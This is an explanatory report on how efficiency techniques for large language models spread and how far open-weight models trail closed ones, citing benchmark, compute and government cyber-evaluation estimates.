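*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, long before Mixtral, when all the experts still ran on every input. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced a version that ran only a few experts on each input. Google then built it into very large Transformers. Its GShard system, published at the end of June 2020, trained a 600-billion-parameter translation model on 2,048 of Google's own chips. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus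 and Zoph, 2021) simplified the router to choose a single expert and reported training up to seven times as fast on the same hardware.

Outsiders couldn't easily use any of this. He, Qiu and colleagues, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, complained in *FastMoE* (2021) that the only system able to train such models at scale depended on Google's chips and software and wasn't public. Google's paper now links to code and trained models. In March 2021, nine months after GShard, the team released code that worked across many Nvidia GPUs.

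The code from He and colleagues worked, but it was slow across several machines. The experts sit on different GPUs, so every layer has to send tokens out to them and collect the results. Two networked GPUs ran at only half the speed of a single one, and eight were 2.5 times as fast as two, so by that measure eight GPUs did only slightly more work than one. Other public systems soon followed. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) lists several, including Microsoft's own, which had trained a 10-billion-parameter translation model in a fifth of the usual time.

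Another two years passed before Mixtral became the best open-weight chat model. Jiang and colleagues describe its design as similar to GShard's, except that Mixtral has experts in every layer instead of every other one and uses a simpler rule for choosing the second expert. Li credits Mixtral with showing that the established method worked in an open general-purpose model, from pretraining through deployment. GShard's basic design took about 41 months to reach a leading open-weight model, and code for it that ran on Nvidia chips was publicly available for more than two and a half years of that time.

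DeepSeek then split the experts into many smaller ones and added a shared expert that every token uses, so that the others don't all have to learn the same basics. A layer that picks 2 of 8 experts for each token has 28 possible combinations, while DeepSeek-V3, which picks 8 of 256, has about 400 trillion. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) went further, with 384 experts and only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters used for each token. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B (2025) has 128 experts per layer.

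### Speculative decoding

To generate one token, a large model has to read all its weights from memory, which is 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic units are idle for most of this time, so checking several tokens at once takes hardly longer than generating one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used this spare capacity in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected token with its own, and the small model continues drafting from there.

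The number of tokens gained depends on how often the large model accepts the draft. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted if the ones before it were. The large model adds one token of its own in every run, so the average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4 tokens per run instead of one.

The acceptance rule keeps the output statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone. If the small model gives a word probability q and the large model gives it p, the large model accepts the word with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. For example, if the next word is either "Steven" or "Quentin", the large model might give them 70% and 30%, and the small one 90% and 10%. The small model drafts "Steven" 90% of the time, and the large model accepts it with probability 0.7/0.9, so "Steven" comes out 70% of the time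 and "Quentin" the other 30%.

*Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) reports that a 60-million-parameter drafter made an 11-billion-parameter model about three times as fast at translation. Speed-ups elsewhere were often smaller. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) found that the original method made the open-weight model Vicuna-33B between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast on several kinds of task. The gain also shrinks when a server already has enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

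Speculative decoding spread quickly. Google published the method in November 2022, and a team at DeepMind published much the same idea in February 2023. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used public library for running language models, released a variant called assisted generation in May 2023, six months after Google's paper. No open developer had to train a new large model, because the method works with existing ones. By October 2026, the public serving programs vLLM and TensorRT-LLM both had documentation for speculative decoding, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites that documentation.

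### Serving a large mixture-of-experts model across many chips

In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so an average expert processes one token in 32. If one chip is generating answers for 256 users, each expert gets only about 8 tokens at a time, and the chip spends far longer reading an expert's weights than computing with them. A smaller model like Mixtral mostly avoids this problem.

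DeepSeek solved this by pooling the work of many chips. Reading a prompt needs a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer needs a lot of memory access. When the same chips do both, new prompts keep interrupting answers in progress, so DeepSeek gives each job its own group of machines. Within a group, every chip stores only a few experts and receives the tokens meant for them from all the other chips, which is called expert parallelism. If 72 chips each serve 256 users, an average expert gets 576 tokens per step instead of 8. Storing fewer experts also leaves each chip more room for key-value caches, so it can serve more users.

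Moving tokens between chips takes time, so DeepSeek splits each batch in two, and the chips compute one half while the tokens of the other half are in transit. Some experts also receive many more tokens than others, so DeepSeek puts extra copies of the busiest experts on different chips to even out the load.

DeepSeek described the whole system on 1 March 2025, after releasing several of the main components as public code over the previous week. On 5 May the developers of SGLang, a public serving program, announced a working reproduction in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). They ran it on 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips.

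| Throughput per node, in tokens per second | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, live service | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek, live service without cached input | 32,200 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek, published test run | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, headline result | 52,300 | 22,300 |
| SGLang, closest match to DeepSeek's test run | 50,302 | 17,373 |

DeepSeek's and SGLang's headline numbers aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's *open infra index* gives the 73,700 figure, but according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), 56.3% of the input tokens were cached from earlier requests, so the system didn't have to process them again. SGLang's lead in output is also misleading because its test used shorter texts and ideal conditions, while DeepSeek was serving real users.

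The test runs offer a fairer comparison. SGLang was 20% slower than DeepSeek at reading prompts, and the gap fell to about 6% when its developers simulated a perfectly even load. It was 6.6% slower at writing answers, but that figure is also partly simulated, because its developers estimated the effect of DeepSeek's own form of speculative decoding, which SGLang hadn't fully integrated. They had come close to DeepSeek's performance in two months, but hadn't reproduced every part of its system.

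The team had a lot of help. It used DeepSeek's public code for moving tokens between GPUs, for the expert calculations and for balancing the load. A cloud company provided the 96 GPUs, and engineers from Nvidia and LinkedIn contributed. The remaining work still affected speed. Balancing the load made generating text 2.5 times as fast in the team's tests. Overlapping the two half-batches sped up prompt processing by 27 to 35%, but only after the team reordered the program's instructions, because the obvious order left the GPUs idle.

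The method then spread to other models and chips. In July 2025 SGLang's developers used it to run Kimi K2 on 128 chips (LMSYS, *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). By September they were running DeepSeek's models on Nvidia's newer GB200 system at 13,386 output tokens per second per chip (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP*, 2025). This was 4.8 times their H100 speed, though part of the gain came from better chips and less precise numbers. vLLM, a rival public program, adopted several of the same DeepSeek components and reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip.

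By mid-2026 the public version covered DeepSeek's V4 model, and the remaining gains were smaller. A new way of dividing work among duplicate experts raised total throughput by 0.8% to 7.3%, according to LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026). A new model can still need a lot of tuning at first. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a 100-fold improvement in V4's serving performance in 26 days. The gain was probably that large because the first version ran so poorly.

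### FlashAttention and EAGLE-3

Some efficiency techniques start outside frontier labs. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published the FlashAttention paper and code in May 2022. FlashAttention reduces the memory needed for attention scores, the numbers that measure how well each query matches each key. A text of 32,000 tokens has about a billion query-key pairs per head. In 16-bit numbers, the scores for 64 heads would fill 131 GB in every layer. Grouped-query attention doesn't reduce this, because all 64 heads still have their own queries.

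A standard program writes the scores to the chip's large main memory, then reads them back to compute the weights. FlashAttention never stores the full table of scores. It loads a small block of keys and values into the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, computes the scores for that block, and adds the weighted values to a running total. Because the weights depend on all the scores, it also keeps track of the largest score so far and the sum needed to scale the weights, and corrects the running total as each new block arrives. The result matches ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

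FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic in training, because it recomputes some scores instead of storing them, but it saves so much memory traffic that it is faster overall. Steven Byrnes, a self-described non-expert, writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that it apparently made some training set-ups about three times as fast and sped up others by less.

Developers could switch to FlashAttention without changing the model's design. Falcon 40B used it in May 2023, a year after publication. Companies later helped to maintain and extend it. LinkedIn engineers optimised a newer version for SGLang, and by October 2025 SGLang included a version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025). Like FlashAttention, the Muon optimiser began outside the big labs.

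EAGLE-3, published in March 2025 by a team of mostly university researchers, improves on Google's idea of speculative decoding. The original method needs a separate small model to write the drafts, while EAGLE-3 attaches a drafting component to the large model that is 2 to 5% of its size. This component can use the large model's internal calculations as well as the text. By December 2025, Google was using EAGLE-3 on its cloud service, Vertex AI, to run open-weight models two to three times as fast, according to LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025). Google served these models with SGLang, so both the drafting method and the serving software came from outside the company.

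EAGLE-3 still drafts tokens one at a time, but a drafter that uses diffusion can propose a whole block at once. *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs* (Yu, Mu and colleagues, May 2026), by a joint team from Google and the University of California, San Diego, reported a threefold speed-up with a diffusion drafter. In March, *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) had already cited a paper on one such drafter, DFlash. DFlash was less than a year old at the end of 2026, so it is too early to compare its spread with that of techniques that took three years.

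### Which step takes longest?

| Technique | First publication | Usable public code | Leading open model or major service | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Google, November 2019 | In the paper | Falcon 40B, May 2023, in grouped form | 42 months |
| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Same month | Falcon 40B, May 2023; Llama 2, July 2023 | 0 to 2 months |
| Mixture-of-experts Transformers | Google, June 2020 | March 2021 | Mixtral, December 2023 | 41 months |
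| Speculative decoding | Google, November 2022 | May 2023 | Hugging Face's library, May 2023 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek's expert-parallel serving | DeepSeek, March 2025 | May 2025 | SGLang, May 2025 | 2 months |
| FlashAttention | Universities, May 2022 | Same month | Falcon 40B, May 2023 | 12 months |
| EAGLE-3 | Mostly universities, March 2025 | Same month | Google's Vertex AI, December 2025 | 9 months |

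In the two slowest cases, most of the delay came after usable code was public. Multi-query attention needed no code beyond what was in the paper, and mixture of experts had public GPU code after nine months. To use either one, open developers still had to commit an expensive training run to a design that few of them had tried. By contrast, a team could try speculative decoding or expert-parallel serving on an existing model and go back to the old software if the technique failed.

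For much of the 42-month lag between Shazeer's paper and Falcon 40B, hardly anyone, inside or outside Google, had a large model whose cache was worth shrinking. Google itself took more than two years to go from the paper to PaLM, and Falcon 40B came 13 months after PaLM. The long waits therefore don't show that open developers were incapable of using these designs.

Like the replication times, these lags leave out any time a lab used a technique before publishing it, so each one is a minimum. Shazeer must have trained the test models before writing about them. DeepSeek's description of its serving system included statistics from 24 hours of live traffic, so the company was already running the system before it published the description, and the two months that SGLang's developers needed don't include that time.

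The papers contain few clues to how long such periods lasted. The grouped-query attention paper cites a guide to measuring speed on Google's chips, accessed in November 2022, six months before publication. The experiments may date from then, but several members of the team had written another paper on fast inference that year and could have copied the reference from it. Leviathan and colleagues write that speculative decoding entered Google's products after the 2022 paper, but they don't say when internal tests began.

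## How far behind are open models now?

Outsiders can't tell when a lab developed the techniques it keeps secret, but they can compare the models it sells with models anyone can download. These comparisons measure the capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model (one available only through its developer's service) and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. At the end of 2026, most estimates fall between three and eight months, and they differ mainly because evaluators use different tests. Even a short lag doesn't mean that open developers have learned the labs' techniques.

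### Looking back from an open model's score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index, which rates models from different years on one scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the time from the first day that a closed model with at least the same score was publicly available to the day the open model's weights became public.

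The best open-weight model in December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level in June, 175 days before Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

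The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, then drops, so figures for release days show the gap at its smallest. It is also debatable which date counts as an open model's release. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Measured to 23 October, Kimi was only 52 days behind.

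Small differences in score can change the lag a lot, because the best closed-model score rises in jumps. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out 84 days apart. If no other closed model set a record in between, an open model scoring just above Fable 5 would look almost three months closer to the frontier than one scoring just below it.

This method also can't measure how many months ahead the newest closed model is until an open model matches its score. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. The lead in points can change quickly. On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch, 3 points behind the leader. By 4 December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

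### Epoch AI's averages

Raschka's figures describe individual models. Epoch AI has twice estimated the average lag, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index of general ability.

An index like this has to combine different tests. A benchmark can't be used to distinguish between models once they answer nearly every question correctly, so models from different years have often taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method for putting the tests on one scale. If several models have taken both of two tests, their results show which test is harder and by how much. A model that took only the first test can then be compared with one that took only the second. The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

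In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded the lag down to three months. The best closed score at a given time was higher by an average of 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Seven points is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

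The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The interval was 7 to 11 points, much narrower than in the first estimate.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the phrase "not significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those runs. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, so this rule can treat the two as level even though Gemini is probably better. When Epoch AI required the open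 model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The measured lag of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B depends heavily on the starting point. It was 16 months counting from the release of GPT-4, but 71 days by Raschka's method, which counts from the release of GPT-4o. On the ECI, Llama matched the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had no lag. The 16-month figure measures how long people waited for an open-weight model to match GPT-4, while the other two measure how up to date Llama was when it was released.

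### Government tests and hacking

Government evaluators run their own tests, many of them on hacking, because a defender wants to know how soon attackers will be able to download a capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

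One kind consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Some need only a general technical background, and the hardest need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The other kind is a simulated company network that a model has to break into by itself. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated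 networks than short tasks.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the best American and Chinese models across five domains. It scores them on a scale where a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, the longest lag among the main estimates for a single model.

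AISI, CAISI and the industry research firm SemiAnalysis all tested GLM-5.2, which makes it possible to compare different tests on the same model. SemiAnalysis ran tests of coding, web research and customer service for *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

| Evaluator | What it tested | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
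| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding and other computer work | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

The evaluators agree closely when they test similar things. Their results vary mostly with the kind of work tested, and GLM-5.2 was weakest on the longest task.

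Later hacking results are mixed. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That is longer than GLM-5.2's four months on short tasks, but closed models had made a big jump in between. AISI had warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat that jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. That puts Kimi four to five months behind, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

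### Public tests and private ones

Developers can train for a public benchmark, either on purpose or because its questions end up in the training data. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for, so one 2026 analysis compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. For example, where OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass a threshold and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open one, the lag was 4.3 months. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

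Tuning to public tests is probably part of the reason, but other weaknesses in the comparison could also make the private gap look too large. The private benchmarks tested different skills from the public ones, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often ran open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, for example, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

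Other evidence also suggests a longer lag, though. Epoch AI notes that its four-month estimate may be too short, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on its test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, an unusual skill for a developer to train for. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the tests.

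Nathan Lambert, who works on the open-source Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they want to be seen as close behind. But in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) calls it naive to think that tuning for benchmarks explains their success, and says the models are strong. He worries more that a single score doesn't show what the models are good at. The industry changes the skills it tests every 12 to 18 months, and the labs are now moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where few good tests exist and the training data is less public than code. Open models could fall further behind in these fields without any change in the usual indices.

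### Closed models that the public can't use

Every estimate based on public models leaves out the ones that labs have finished training but not released. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues consider a more recent case, Anthropic's Mythos. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it did so 114 days before it released Fable 5. If Mythos was also already as capable as Fable 5, counting those days increases the lag of Amazon's Ergo from 175 days to 289, or about nine and a half months.

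The measured lag depends partly on whether a limited release counts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they compared only one skill. Anyone who counts only models on public sale would start measuring later than April and get a shorter lag.

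Open developers also take time to release their models, as Moonshot did with Kimi's weights. A fair comparison would measure the time between the ends of the two training runs, but developers rarely publish those dates. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays before release are not new. These delays make the true lag longer than the lag between public releases, but they don't necessarily make the lag appear to shrink.

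### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, test each era's models on the benchmarks of the time, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that started the era. The first era's closed model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7 on a combined scale. Llama 2 70B reached only 39.9 in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo a year later with 86. The second era started with o1-preview, which an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

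This pattern rests on three cases, and the middle one is disputable. The original R1 came out four months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues don't count it because it was 12 points short on their tests, but it had already caught up on the index Raschka uses. If the delay was four months rather than 8.5, open models caught up no faster in the third era than in the second. The delay in the first case may also be too long. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than 10 points, so an open model that Cloutier and colleagues didn't test could have passed it earlier.

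Raschka's release-day figures don't fall steadily either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

AISI has better evidence that the gap is narrowing, at least for hacking. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI did the testing both times, so a change of evaluator can't explain the difference. In December 2025, it also reported that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between 4 and 8 months, but that finding relied on other people's data.

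In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that open models stay about six months behind, even though a new one sets off excitement every four to six months. He expects the lag to remain between six and nine months, and is surprised that open models have kept up at all against labs with so much more money. The analysis of public and private benchmarks suggests instead that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both kinds of test.

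Epoch AI's estimate of the gap also rose, from three months to four, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the later figure lies well inside the earlier one's confidence interval and Epoch AI changed its method between the two. The evidence doesn't establish a trend in either direction for general ability.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how one model can give a misleading impression of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at designing web pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the newest closed models at hacking. Mowshowitz thought that the lag had become shorter in months but that each month now mattered more,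 because AI was improving faster. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Matching a score without the lab's techniques

A developer can match a closed model's score without the lab's methods by using more compute, tuning the model to the tests, or using distillation. Comparing training compute isn't enough to tell which the developer did. Meta probably used more compute than OpenAI to match GPT-4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's 150, but Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as much.

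If those estimates are right, Moonshot matched OpenAI's result approximately, less than six months later, with far less training compute. But the GPT-5 figure is speculative, and we can't tell from the scores whether Moonshot rediscovered OpenAI's methods, found better ones or trained its model on closed models' answers. OpenAI may also have become more efficient in the meantime.

Prices for using the models are also hard to interpret, because they include whatever profit each company chooses to take. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. Efficient design probably accounts for some of these differences.

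The estimates also describe large companies. The developers of the leading open-weight models include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, which are unlike the volunteers who tried to copy GPT-3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they would fill 6 terabytes, or the memory of 75 chips with 80 GB each. A university group can download the model on the day of its release, but it could be many years before the group can train one like it, compared with the 64 days that separated Moonshot from Anthropic.

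## How much of a leading lab's advantage is unpublished technique?

A closed lab's lead of a few months could come from more compute, better data or unpublished methods. People inside the labs rarely put numbers on the methods, but Amodei did in January 2025. He put single compute multipliers at 1.2x, 2x and occasionally 10x, and he also gave a yearly rate. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the factor was about 4, apparently including more efficient use of hardware. Two 2x multipliers a year would produce that, as would seven or eight 1.2x multipliers.

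A rate of 4x a year doesn't put a lab 4x ahead, because outsiders improve too. The advantage depends on how long the lab's methods stay private. If methods improve by a factor of r each year and outsiders get every one of them d months late, then

advantage = r^(d/12)

If new techniques cut the compute needed to train an equally good model by a factor of four each year (r = 4), a six-month delay gives the lab an advantage of 4^0.5, or 2x. A follower would then need twice the lab's compute to match its model. The advantage is smaller if outsiders discover some of the methods themselves.

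Amodei used the 4x rate to argue that DeepSeek's V3 was "on-trend at best". On that trend, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train by the time V3 came out. V3 was also weaker, by roughly a factor of two in compute, so it could cost about an eighth as much as the older American models without a breakthrough. If he is right, a company outside the American labs had stayed close to their rate of improvement. But Amodei runs a competitor and published no data behind the 4x, so the figure needs checking against independent evidence.

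### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate company know-how from compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, adjusted for guessing. Then they fitted one equation to all of them:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

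- y is the model's score and C is its training compute, from the 6ND formula.
- δ is the same for all models released in the same period. It stands for progress that everyone shares.
- ν is the same for all models from one developer. This is the "secret sauce".
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

The left side is the score in log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 2 for 88%. β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to about 69%. Any other effect x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/β). For the newest models δ was 0.69, so a model from late 2024 or early 2025 needed about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) than one from 2022–23 to get the same score.

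A 7.5x gain over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of those two periods is about 3.5x a year, close to Amodei's guess. But the progress wasn't steady. δ was already 0.70 for models from late 2023 to mid-2024, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer about 14%. Almost half of the variation, 47%, belongs to individual models. The picture at the frontier is different. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to its compute, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. They also broke down the change between the two, and did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%:

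| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that difference alone more than accounts for its better score. In the second comparison, compute fell 50-fold while the score barely changed, and shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the reduction.

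The most doubtful number in the analysis is the compute figure for GPT-4.5, an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It is 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and looks too high. If GPT-4.5 used only a twentieth as much compute as estimated, compute's contribution drops from 2.9 to 1.9, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks oddly inefficient for an OpenAI model. Compute still explains about three quarters of the improvement in that case, so the main finding holds.

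In the regression, Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Because the baseline is small developers, many of them non-profits, the 61x doesn't measure one frontier lab's lead over another, or over DeepSeek. The regression is nearly useless for that comparison. Its coefficients imply a multiplier of about 10x for OpenAI, or 4.6 times DeepSeek's, but a rough 95% range for OpenAI runs from 0.2x to 550x. Anthropic's estimate is just as imprecise.

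Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After the regression controls for compute, date and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, or 186 times on a mathematics benchmark. A company can presumably use the same secrets in all the models it trains in a given year, so something else must cause much of this spread.

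### What a developer effect can hide

The regression doesn't separate secret techniques from anything else that raises a company's scores per FLOP. The two companies with the largest effects, Microsoft and Nvidia, publish the weights of many of their small models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what artificial training data can do. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it, and the regression doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model.

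Tuning a model to the test has the same effect. Most of the 809 models are adapted versions of about 200 base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version the token count of its base. If someone trained one of these versions further on exam-like questions, its score would rise with almost no increase in its recorded compute. Errors in compute estimates also matter, especially for closed labs. If outsiders overestimate the compute behind all of OpenAI's models, OpenAI looks less skilful than it is.

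The regression would also miss some real secrets. When a lab adopts a method halfway through the period, part of the gain is counted in ε. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Reasoning training was the most important method a lab was keeping secret at the time. When they included the ten models, compute remained the main driver of frontier progress, but by a smaller margin.

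### Techniques that pay off more at larger scale

The equation also assumes that a good method is a fixed multiplier, worth the same to small and large developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main published improvements of the past decade. Their Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3.

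Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than 2x each, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x over an older LSTM model, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x more efficient. Estimating a lab's advantage by multiplying the gains from each of its techniques, as in Amodei's account, may therefore give too high a figure.

Only two improvements clearly grew with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and training text. A Transformer's errors fall faster than an LSTM's as compute C increases. If the error above some minimum shrinks as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, the compute multiplier grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If b is 1.5 times a, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the multiplier ten times as large.

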